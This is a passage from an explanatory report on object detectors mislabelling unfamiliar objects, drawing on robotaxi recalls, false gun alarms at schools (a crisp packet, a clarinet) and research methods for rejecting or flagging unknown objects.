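Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In a simulation of the crash, the company found that a newer version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version had other changes, including better recognition of the pedestrian, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed.

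The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It also made a finding about Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off while it was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

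### Recalls of robotaxis

The robotaxi recalls from 2024 to 2026 described here include several failures to detect or respond to something on the road, but none clearly involves software assigning a known class to an object outside its list of classes. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because manufacturers write the recall reports published by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and seldom include the software's list of classes or the label it gave an object.

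Waymo's recall over chains and gates is the most likely candidate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the object, but doesn't specify which applied to each collision. The report also doesn't establish whether a chain across a road was an unknown object for Waymo's software, though it could well have been.

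Two recalls by Zoox, another robotaxi company, involve known classes. In April 2025, a Zoox vehicle collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edges out of a driveway and stops, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the road. The fault is in predicting the car's path, which can be wrong even when the car is labeled correctly.

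The other, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerns a person lying right beside a stopped or very slow vehicle. In rare cases the software could lose track of the person and the vehicle could drive off. A person is a known class, so this is a tracking failure in an unusual setting.

Waymo's school bus recall concerns a fault in behaviour. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, so they had evidently detected a reason to stop. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the software update had worked.

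Construction zones are harder to classify, because a vehicle may detect every cone without recognising that the cones close a lane. In April 2026, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. In May, seven vehicles near San Francisco entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the software failing to recognise the zone, prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, or both. The causes therefore appear to be a mixture of familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement and poor planning.

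Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem continued. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes later recalls over closed freeway lanes and over intersections where a person directs traffic. California had barred the company's robotaxis from freeways a few days earlier.

In June 2026 a Zoox vehicle drove through heavy smoke into the scene of an active fire, then braked hard and tried to steer away. This was probably a missed detection of something known, rather than an encounter with something outside the detector's classes, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the recall's software update as improving an existing ability to detect smoke.

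### Sensing obstacles without naming them

A vehicle can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. Lidar and radar measure the distance to a camel as they would to a car, and a planner can steer around anything solid. *Beyond Known Objects* notes that deployed systems often rely on several kinds of sensor and on cautious fallbacks such as an emergency stop, instead of trying to recognise unknown objects in perception. This is the best argument against assuming that a detector's open-set errors will cause crashes.

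Li and colleagues used a method of this kind to find candidates for CODA. It first removes the lidar points on the ground, then groups neighbouring points into objects. It puts two points from neighbouring laser beams in the same group if the angle between the longer beam and the line joining the points is above a fixed limit.

Suppose the beams are 1 degree apart. If they hit the side of a camel at 10 m and 9.9 m, the angle is about 60 degrees. If one beam hits the camel at 10 m and the other passes it and hits a wall at 20 m, the angle is only about 1 degree, so the method, which doesn't require a class at any step, separates the points.

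The full method also uses camera images to remove buildings, vegetation and common road users. The researchers tested it on 309 scenes that they had selected without using the method. At an IoU of 0.5, it found 24% of the medium-sized unusual objects and 45% of the large ones, while Faster R-CNN found 7% and 8%. At an IoU of 0.3, which may be enough for avoiding an obstacle, the method found 40% and 64%, while Faster R-CNN found 26% and 29%.

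The method was therefore much better than the detector but still missed many objects. Removing the ground points also removes small things lying on the road, and the method discards very small or distant groups of points. The method also needs the camera because lidar points alone are not enough to tell an obstacle from harmless surroundings.

Another approach is an occupancy grid, which divides the area around the vehicle into cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something. Each sensor reading updates the estimate. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent readings each indicate a 70% chance that it is occupied, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the probability rises to 93%. The planner can then avoid the cell regardless of what is in it.

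A basic grid shows where the camel is now, but not where it will be in three seconds. More elaborate grids also estimate how the contents of each cell are moving. That would be enough to predict the position of a camel that keeps walking, but not to predict that a camel standing at the roadside is about to step out. Knowing that it is an animal would help in that case.

A grid also does not show whether the vehicle can safely drive over or through an object. A plastic bag and a rock can both make a cell register as occupied. A planner that responds to both in the same way will either brake unnecessarily often or eventually hit something solid.

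A Waymo recall shows how this judgement can go wrong. In May 2024 one of its vehicles hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision, including that perception gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The software had registered the pole, so the error was in judging its importance, and the report does not indicate that poles were an unknown class.

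Waymo's flooding recall is similar. In April 2026, an empty vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The vehicle had correctly detected the possible hazard but did not respond strongly enough.

Making vehicles more cautious also has risks. An NHTSA document on Zoox describes a March 2025 recall of software that sometimes wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard, which could lead another road user to hit the vehicle from behind. Such braking would be more common if vehicles made an emergency stop for every unidentified object. Better labels could reduce it, since a vehicle that recognises a plastic bag need not stop for it.

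### What ISO 21448 asks

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that are unsafe even though nothing in them has broken, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a detector with no camel class can work exactly as designed and still miss a camel or label it as a vehicle.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. It does not require a list of every object a vehicle might meet, which would be impossible, and developers must set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

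If developers haven't thought of camels, a camel on the road is an unknown hazardous scenario. Once they learn of it from a test drive or an accident elsewhere, it becomes a known one, and they can add a camel class or change how the planner treats unidentified objects.

Finding rare scenarios takes a lot of driving. If dangerous encounters happen at random at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million kilometres, a fleet must drive about 3 million kilometres without a dangerous encounter. This evidence applies only to the roads and software tested, so driving only in Europe provides little information about encounters with camels.

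Developers also have to notice the encounters. If a detector labels a camel as a vehicle and the camel stays in its lane, the car drives past and may record the camel as an ordinary vehicle. Developers who track only collisions and sudden braking would then count the drive as evidence of safety. To find the error, they would need to compare the detector's labels with another source, such as lidar or a person reviewing the video.

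## Why are weapon detectors and other alarm systems exposed?

An alarm system uses a detector with a very short list of target classes, such as guns in a school's camera footage or prohibited items in baggage X-rays. Targets are rare, so almost everything in the images is something else. When the detector labels an object as a target with a high enough score, somebody acts on it, for instance by opening a bag or sending police to a school.

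If a detector's only class is "gun", every phone, umbrella and trombone in a school is an unknown object. The only wrong label it can give them is "gun", which sets off the alarm. A detector trained on VOC can give an unknown object, such as an elephant, any of 20 wrong labels, most of them harmless.

### How rare targets make most alarms false

Suppose 100 real targets and 5,000 unknown objects pass a detector. It catches 90 of the targets and labels 2% of the unknown objects as targets. It therefore raises 190 alarms, and 100 of them (53%) are false, even though it handled 90% of the targets and 98% of the unknown objects correctly.

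If the target is ten times rarer, the detector catches 9 of 10. The unknown objects still cause 100 false alarms, so 100 of 109 alarms (92%) are now false. In general, with T targets, a share r of them caught, U unknown objects and a share f of them mislabelled, the false share of alarms is

U f / (U f + T r)

When real targets are rarer, there are fewer real alarms but just as many false ones. For only one alarm in ten to be false in the second case, the detector could mislabel no more than one of the 5,000 unknown objects, or 0.02% instead of 2%.

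A school district needs a very low error rate because its software checks so many objects. The Baltimore Banner reports that gun-detection software searches images from 9,500 school cameras in Baltimore County, Maryland. If each camera recorded 200 hand-held objects a day, the software would examine 1.9 million of them. Even if it mistook only one in a million for a gun, the district would have about two false alarms every school day, whether or not anyone brought a gun.

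The software also gets many pictures of each object. If a phone appears in 300 frames and each frame has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the overall chance that the phone triggers one is about 0.3%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be lower. But a moving hand passes through many positions, and one that looks like a grip on a pistol may be enough to trigger an alarm.

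Raising the confidence threshold would reduce these alarms but increase the risk of missing a gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. The school used software from Omnilert, which also supplies Baltimore County. WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a lawsuit alleging that the software failed to detect the handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on this allegation. A school that fears a missed gun more than a false alarm has good reason to keep the threshold low.

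### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff review what the software flags and forward the more convincing cases to the school district. The district's safety staff then either cancel the alert or confirm it and call the police.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him. According to a later lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. Omnilert's reviewers thought the picture showed a gun and forwarded it.

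According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the district's safety staff and a police representative had cancelled it by 7:06. The school's principal had also received the alert and at 7:17 reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The principal had not noticed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that enlarging the picture on a phone could cause a user to miss the message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department.

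Allen and three friends sued the school district, the police, Omnilert and others in November 2026. They say eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

*Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile) reports that Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended". A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the mistake came from the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it, and that the picture still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who had seen the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

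The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, and not to the packet alone. This is compatible with Omnilert's explanation. A detector scores a whole region, so if nearly every gun in its training pictures was in someone's hand, the grip may have come to raise the "gun" score. That would make the grip one of the familiar features that Dietterich and Guyer describe, but this is a guess, because we can't tell from the public accounts what the software had learned.

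The inspector general's figures are also a rare record of how many alerts a working system produces. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the district and fewer than four required a police call.

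The lawsuit goes too far in treating the other 99% of forwarded alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A school may well want to know about a realistic toy pistol.

Districts also differ in what they count as a false alarm. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software, and its head of school security told The Baltimore Banner in 2025 that it had produced no false positives. But he also described calling the parents of flagged students who had been playing with toy weapons, so he evidently didn't count those alerts as errors. His district sends alerts only to its security team, not to principals.

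### The clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes, another gun-detection system, flagged a student with a clarinet, and the alert put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police.

Zalaznick reports in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* that the alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched the classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the picture, the rifle might be a band instrument.

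The student really was wearing camouflage, according to the police report described in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). Wilkins, in *AI Sends School Into Lockdown*, quotes a message in which the school said the student held the instrument "as if it were a weapon". Here too, the official explanation for much of the error is how someone held the object.

Human review failed in both cases. In Florida, the reviewers agreed with the software. In Baltimore County, the vendor's reviewers also agreed with it. The district's staff rejected the alert within two minutes, but the rejection didn't reach the principal in time.

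Review can still help a great deal. If reviewers reject 95% of the 100 false alarms in the earlier example and confirm all nine real ones, five of the remaining 14 alarms are false, so the false share drops from 92% to 36%. These assumptions are optimistic, because reviewers see the same picture that misled the detector, and the false alarms that reach them are the ones that look most like guns.

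TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports a later case in which Hempfield Area High School switched off Wi-AI, which uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, so frequent mistakes are less surprising than they would be in a finished product. The case suggests that such false alarms are not limited to cameras, but it provides no evidence about how image features cause them.

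### Were these open-set errors?

Public accounts of the crisp packet and clarinet cases do not show whether such objects were in the training data. Omnilert may have trained its software on thousands of pictures of students holding snacks, all treated as background, or on none. ZeroEyes may likewise have used many pictures of musical instruments as background, or none.

Under the broad definition, which depends only on the list of classes, both incidents are open-set errors if the vendor's list includes neither "crisp packet" nor "clarinet", which seems very likely. Under the narrow definition of Miller and colleagues, they count only if the detector's training images contained no such objects.

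What a vendor should do next depends on whether the training pictures contained clarinets. If there were none, adding some would probably prevent this mistake, but the next one might involve a trombone or a folded tripod. If there were already plenty, adding more may not help much, and the vendor would do better to look for pictures of people holding harmless objects the way they would hold a rifle.

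### Aircraft in radar images

Unlike the school case, a study of aircraft detection in satellite radar images measured detector errors with known training data. In *OSAD*, Xiao, Li and Wang (2024) used 57 large images from a Chinese satellite, in which experts had labelled eight types of aircraft. They trained detectors on pictures containing only five of the types, then added one, two or three of the remaining types to the test pictures.

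The table shows the A-OSE, the number of boxes that labeled an unknown aircraft as a known type. OSAD, the researchers' own detector, can also output "unknown".

| Unknown types in the test | Aircraft in the test, known and unknown | A-OSE, Faster R-CNN | mAP on known types, Faster R-CNN | A-OSE, OSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 35 | 96.7 | 32 |
| 2 | 681 | 55 | 95.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 826 | 96 | 95.8 | 59 |

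Faster R-CNN's errors almost tripled while the number of aircraft rose by 38%. Its mAP did not reflect these errors: it stayed at about 96, slightly above the 94.2 it reached when the test contained no unknown types.

Many of these errors may have had low scores. Xiao and colleagues measured wilderness impact, the loss of precision due to unknown objects, at a score threshold of 0.5. For Faster R-CNN it was 0 with one unknown type, which suggests that none of the 35 errors scored that high. It was 4.5% with two unknown types and 2.7% with three, so in those cases some errors would have reached an operator using that threshold.

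Aircraft and warships are hard cases because every unknown type resembles the known ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, give the example of a new type of destroyer, which is still a warship and a ship. A detector would be right to label it "ship", but labeling it as an older class of destroyer could set off an alarm about a vessel that isn't there.

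### What makes a deployment exposed

A rough estimate of the harm from these errors multiplies four quantities:

harm = N × f × (1 − v) × h

The harm from false alarms depends on how many unknown objects the system encounters, the share it labels as targets, the share of those false alarms that a check stops before anyone acts, and the harm done by each wrong action. If a system encounters 5,000 unknown objects and labels 2% of them as targets, a check that stops 95% of the false alarms still leaves five wrong actions. At an airport, each might mean a few minutes of delay while staff open a suitcase, but if each sends armed police to a group of teenagers, one could end in a death.

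The number of unknown objects depends on where and how long the system runs. Education Week (2026) quotes an expert's warning that "Schools are not airports", because schools have no secure area where detection runs from opening to closing time. Airport passengers also put their bags through the checkpoint machine one at a time, while school cameras record whatever people are carrying, in any light and at any distance.

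The share of unseen objects that a detector mislabels depends mainly on how closely they resemble known classes, as in the tests of near and far unknowns by Montoya and colleagues. In a school, resemblance seems to include posture as well as shape, so an object that looks nothing like a gun on a table may look like one in a hand. An object that looks enough like a gun to mislead the detector is also more likely to mislead a reviewer, so a vendor's average figure for v may be too high for the alarms that matter most.

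The sooner someone must act on a detection, the less time there is to check it. A gun alert allows a minute or two, less than a camera-trap label but more than an obstacle in front of a vehicle. In Baltimore County, that was enough time for safety staff to check the alert and cancel it. But a check can prevent harm only if the response waits for it. The principal could start a police response separately, and the first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

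## What reduces the error, and at what cost?

The simplest remedy is to raise the confidence threshold, but too many open-set errors score as high as correct detections. Lee and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC. At its usual threshold, it made 17,155 detections on VOC pictures and 1,216 on COCO pictures without known classes. Raising the threshold enough to remove 5% of the VOC detections (about 860) would remove only 28% of the COCO detections (about 340) and leave the other 72% with their false labels.

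Raising the confidence threshold further would remove more false labels, but also more correct detections. In one example that Miller and colleagues show, a mislabelled sheep scored 98%, so removing its false label would mean discarding every cow and horse detection that scores 98% or less.

Another simple rule uses the background score, which detectors otherwise ignore. Wu and colleagues discarded any detection for which background scored higher than every known class. On BDD100K, precision rose from 61% to 76%, while recall fell from 72% to 64% and mAP fell by 1.2 points. The lost detections included distant, partly hidden cars. These figures come from images of known classes, so they measure the rule's effect on known objects, not how many mislabeled unknown objects it removes.

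### Scoring each box and rejecting misfits

Another remedy is to score how familiar each detected box looks and reject the least familiar ones. The table gives the FPR95 of four such scores in percent, where lower is better. These figures come from the standard test, so they are more useful for comparing filters than for predicting error rates.

| Score | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
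|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 72.0 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| Energy | 57.4 | 59.7 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| VOS | 46.4 | 54.4 | 45.9 | 37.0 |
| PLUM | 44.2 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 13.9 |

The first row is equivalent to raising the confidence threshold. The energy score uses the logits before the softmax discards their absolute strength. With its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar, it is

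log Σ_k e^(z_k)

In the earlier example with a cow logit of 6, the energy score is about 6.1. Subtracting 5 from every logit lowers it to 1.1 but leaves the softmax score for cow at 0.90. Energy should therefore catch objects that match every class weakly, and on VOC and COCO it lowers the FPR95 by almost 15 points. But the AUROC hardly changes (83.2% for the softmax score and 83.6% for energy), so the softmax's removal of information about the overall size of the logits is probably not the main cause of the error in this detector.

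VOS also changes the training. It models the features of each known class as a bell-shaped cloud, generates artificial points in its sparse outer parts, and trains the detector to treat them as unfamiliar. This requires retraining, whereas PLUM works on an already trained detector and adds no second pass through the network. The detector's accuracy on known classes stays the same until the filter rejects something.

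PLUM's advantage over energy fits the earlier finding that the backbone features contain evidence the detector doesn't use. With VOC and COCO, PLUM still accepts 44% of the unknown detections, or about 540 of 1,216. SAFE had a lower FPR95 than PLUM in two of the four pairings, but it relies partly on the source of the image.

Older filters measured uncertainty by running a detector several times with random parts switched off, or by running several detectors. Miller and colleagues note that this can slow a detector from about 30 pictures a second to 5. Their own method, GMM-Det, needs only one run. During training, an extra penalty pulls the logits of each known class towards a fixed centre:

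‖l − c_y‖

Here l is the list of logits for an object, and c_y is the centre for its class, with a positive value for that class and equal negative values for all the others. After training, GMM-Det models the cluster of logits around each centre and rejects any detection that fits none of the clusters. It can therefore reject a detection whose "horse" logit is far above those of real horses, which limits how much open space gets the label "horse".

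GMM-Det found open-set errors more reliably than the slower methods. In some detections, the class with the highest confidence differed from the class whose cluster fitted best. Between 75% and 97% of these detections were errors, so the mismatch could serve as a further warning.

Filters also can't recover an object that the detector didn't draw a box around. When Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS on street scenes and tested it on RoadObstacle, it found only 16 of the 557 unusual objects, while their ordinary detector found 142.

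### Training on lookalikes as background

Wu and colleagues trained detectors not to report lookalikes, instead of filtering the output. They used a language model to suggest categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and collected about 2,000 pictures of these from Caltech 256, a set of photographs that mostly show one object each. They then ran an open-vocabulary detector on the pictures and dropped any in which it found a known class.

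They then trained each detector for another 20 rounds on its original pictures and the new ones together. The new pictures counted entirely as background, so training penalised any known label in them. The classification loss was

L = L_original + λ L_lookalikes

where λ sets how much the lookalikes matter. For Faster R-CNN, mistakes on lookalikes counted ten times as much as mistakes on the original pictures.

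The table shows how many boxes with known-class labels remained on 1,000 pictures of near unknowns at a score threshold of 0.25. The filter compares each box's features with those of its nearest neighbours among known objects.

| Detector and original training | Original | Original with filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
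| YOLOv10, VOC | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 2,150 | 1,332 | 1,201 | 710 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 2,311 | 1,643 | 964 | 386 |

Fine-tuning alone removed more false labels than the filter alone in all six cases, and the two together removed the most. For YOLOv10 on BDD100K, fine-tuning lowered mAP by about one point from a starting value of about 26, a relative drop of roughly 4%. The fine-tuned detector runs as fast as before, and the filter adds about 0.3 milliseconds.

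The counts may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers tracked them on the test images during training and chose a version that balanced few false labels against good mAP. They count boxes, so they don't give the share of unknown objects that a detector mislabels.

Training on closer lookalikes removes more false labels but also makes the detector less likely to report real targets. In a separate comparison, YOLOv10 started with 770 false labels on near unknowns and an mAP of 26.3. Training on the categories whose names were closest in meaning to the known classes reduced the false labels to 143 and mAP to 24.6. Training on the most distant candidate categories reduced them to 226 and 25.2.

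These results suggest that detectors make the error largely because ordinary training includes too few lookalikes. The lookalikes added in training came from different categories than the test objects, so the detectors learned to reject more than the specific categories they were shown. In Faster R-CNN, false labels on BDD100K fell by 85% even with the backbone and feature pyramid kept fixed. The features must therefore have already contained enough evidence to reject many of these objects, but the original detector had not used it. On VOC, false labels fell by only 44%, perhaps because its 20 varied classes have more lookalikes than BDD100K's road-user classes do.

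Detectors learn some errors from the surroundings of objects. Maps of where YOLOv10's features responded most strongly showed that many false "bird" labels came from green vegetation. After fine-tuning, the responses in pictures of known objects were more concentrated on the objects themselves. Other errors remained after fine-tuning and filtering. For example, a bird-shaped plant was still labelled as a bird, and a clothed bear sculpture as a person.

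The same method can fix a particular fault after someone discovers it. A detector trained on BDD100K had labelled horses as pedestrians. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 pictures of horses, its false pedestrian detections on about 900 other horse pictures fell from more than 1,000 to about 300. In a larger test, fine-tuning on 64 pictures removed more than 60% of the false detections and fine-tuning on 200 removed more than 80%, with little gain beyond that. A vendor whose gun detector had labelled a clarinet as a gun could use the method too, provided it checked that the detector still found guns.

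The horse example is less reassuring for a vehicle. As with the camel, a false "pedestrian" label may at least make the car brake, but the fine-tuned detector reports nothing for many of the horses.

### Asking a second model

SAM3-O2D2, which Görnhardt and colleagues published in September 2026, uses SAM 3 to check another detector's labels. It rejects a detection as unknown unless SAM 3 finds the same class in a box that overlaps the detector's box, with an IoU of at least 0.2 in the main tests. Neither model needs further training.

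On the standard test with VOC as known and COCO as unknown, SAM3-O2D2 had an FPR95 of 6.6%. With OpenImages as unknown it was 16.5%, and with BDD100K as known it was 5% or less for both unknown datasets. These results are not directly comparable with PLUM's, because the researchers used Deformable DETR and only the first few hundred images from each dataset. But VOS had an FPR95 of 48.2% on VOC and COCO in their comparison, close to its 46.4% in the other table, so SAM3-O2D2's large advantage is probably real.

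They also ran a harder test, using a VOC-trained detector on the full COCO validation set, where known and unknown objects could appear together. The FPR95 rose to 16.2%. It rose to 20.6% when they accepted SAM 3's box anywhere in the picture, which supports their warning about requiring too little overlap. This test is closer to ordinary use, although it left out detections that matched no labelled object and known objects that the detector assigned to the wrong known class.

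The filter lost far fewer known objects than the usual 5%. On VOC, 4.73 of those 5 percentage points were mistakes by the first detector, such as a wrong class or a box with no object in it. The other 0.27 points were correctly detected objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm, such as an armchair that the detector had reasonably labelled "chair". Other filters may also reject fewer correct detections than their 5% suggests, because the standard test counts every detection on a VOC picture as known, whether or not the label is right.

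Computing time is the larger drawback. The check took about 0.1 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor. SAM 3's image encoder took 63 milliseconds of that, regardless of the number of classes checked. The rest of the check took 36 milliseconds for one class and 53 for three. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 0.1 seconds, and few cars carry such a processor. Checking a million camera-trap pictures would take about 28 hours on one machine, which would be practical for many projects. An alarm system could save most of the time by running SAM 3 only when the first detector reports a target.

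A second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake. In one picture, both models labelled a pineapple as a potted plant, so the system accepted the label. The test includes only objects that the first detector had labelled. The FPR95 therefore measures how often the two models agree on a false label, apart from some known objects left in the test pictures by mistake. SAM 3 was less reliable on small objects, with an FPR95 of 21.7% compared with 3.7% on large ones.

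SAM 3's success shows that most of these pictures contain enough evidence to reject the false label. It doesn't show that a model can recognise something new to it, because SAM 3 was trained on millions of phrases, which probably covered most of the COCO objects that counted as unknown. The first detector mislabelled those objects because its training was narrow. Objects absent from both models' training would be a harder test.

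### Giving the detector an "unknown" output

As the trace of 15,704 unknown objects showed, the detector in *NEST* at first lost most of them to background when it chose its 100 boxes per picture. The paper's remedy is a separate ranker, which predicts how well each box fits an object, whatever the object is. Its training loss is the average of

|s_i − IoU_i|

where s_i is the ranker's score for box i and IoU_i is the box's best overlap with a labelled object. The loss includes only boxes whose overlap exceeds 0.3. Without that limit, the ranker would learn low scores for many boxes on unlabelled objects, which is the usual background problem again. In a trial with five hidden VOC classes, removing the limit reduced the share of hidden objects found from more than 70% to 60%.

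With the ranker, the detector found 43.5% of the unknown objects in the first task of its first benchmark, compared with 24.6% for the best earlier method. Known-class mAP was 62.4, compared with 63.3 for a version without an "unknown" output. Across nine tasks with different numbers and groupings of known classes, the detector found between 29.8% and 43.5% of the unknown objects, so it missed more than half in every task. In the first task, 18.7% of the unknown objects had a suitable box that didn't make the top 100. Another 37.8% were lost earlier, probably mostly because no box fitted them well.

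A detector can find many more unknown objects without mislabelling many fewer. RandBox, which the new detector builds on, found 10.6% of the unknown objects in that first task and gave unknown objects known labels 4,498 times. The new detector found four times as many unknown objects but still made 4,376 such errors. On another benchmark, which divides COCO's classes at random, the errors did fall by half, from 3,582 to 1,779.

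The share of unknown objects found also doesn't account for false "unknown" reports. On the randomly divided benchmark, the detector found 42.5% of the unknown objects when allowed its full 100 reports per picture. When limited to RandBox's average of 5.1 "unknown" reports per picture, it found 12.2%, only slightly more than RandBox's 10.5%. Much of the improvement therefore requires a system that can tolerate many extra reports.

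In *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, Heo, Park and Park (2026) try to separate unknown objects from background within the network. They fix a set of evenly spaced directions in feature space and reserve half for known objects and half for unknown ones. For each region, the detector computes two energy-type scores, s_known and s_unknown, one from each half. Training pushes s_unknown above s_known by a set margin for unknown objects, does the opposite for known objects, and lowers both scores for background.

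Because nobody has labelled the unknown objects, the method has to use some of the unmatched regions as examples of them, and some of these may be background. Heo and colleagues report finding more unknown objects than earlier detectors on every benchmark they used. *NEST* leaves their method out of its comparison because that method keeps a varying number of boxes per picture, and a detector that covered the picture with "unknown" boxes would find almost everything.

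Ilyas and colleagues worked around the lack of labels by making their own unknown objects. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into real street scenes, either on the road or in place of a known object. They then used Grounding DINO to correct the boxes and catch mistakes, such as the generator painting another car. They trained detectors to report the painted objects as one extra class, the opposite of the background training by Wu and colleagues.

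This training raised the share of unusual objects found on RoadObstacle from 25.5% to 85%. On LostAndFound the share rose from 28.7% to 65%, but on RoadAnomaly it fell from 61% to 57%. The training probably helped most where the test pictures, like the painted scenes, showed a few small objects on the road.

On RoadObstacle, the detector made 474 correct reports and 471 false ones, and on LostAndFound it made about two false reports for every correct one. Mean average precision on known classes fell by about two points, and average precision on bicycles fell by 3.5. Painting a quarter as many objects reduced the mean loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit. The method also didn't rely on painting the same kinds of object that appeared in the test. When the researchers removed all 20 overlapping kinds from training, average precision on unusual objects fell by at most 1.5 points in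 the closed-set version.

These results support the earlier explanation that detectors ignore many unknown objects because training has taught them to.

### What happens to the object afterwards

Fine-tuning on lookalikes removes the box, so later parts of the system cannot recover the object from the detector's output. Filters and second models keep the box and mark its label as doubtful. The operator can then delete the box, send it to a person or treat it as an unknown obstacle. An "unknown" output can also provide boxes for objects that a closed-set detector would ignore.

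Whether to delete a doubtful detection depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is unknown, h_u the harm from acting on a false label, and h_k the harm from deleting a correct one. Deleting is the better choice when

p > h_k / (h_k + h_u)

If a program counts cows and both mistakes matter equally, it should delete a detection when p, the probability that the detection is wrong, exceeds 50%. If catching a quoll is 20 times as bad as missing a feral cat, an automatic trap should stay open whenever p is above about 5%. If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a school should delete an alarm only when p exceeds 99.9%. Filter scores don't give p directly, because p also depends on how often unknown objects appear.

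When neither mistake is acceptable, a person can check the doubtful cases. In the VOC and COCO test by Lee and colleagues, PLUM at its 5% limit would flag about 860 known detections and 680 unknown ones, or 8% of the total. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 100 unknown detections, so the filter would make review almost seven times as productive, at least with that mix of pictures. An operator would still need some random checks, because the other 540 unknown detections would keep their false labels and not be flagged for review.

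Human review suits camera traps, where the system can label an uncertain species "animal" until a person checks the image. It also suits alarm systems if the response waits until a reviewer has checked the alert. An "unknown" output doesn't help an alarm system, since a school doesn't need a report of every phone and umbrella. Training on harmless lookalikes suits alarm systems better, because the detector should ignore those objects.

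A self-driving vehicle can't wait for review or safely ignore a camel, so replacing a doubtful "vehicle" label with "unknown obstacle" would be better, provided the planner can predict the object's path without a class label. Comparing several frames or checking with lidar could remove many of the false reports.

A broader label would also help the planner, and *NEST* includes a second component that places unknown objects in groups such as "animal" or "furniture". With 60 known classes, this component chose the right group for about half of the unknown objects that the detector found. The detector missed most unknown objects, so only 27% of all unknown objects were both found and placed in the right group.
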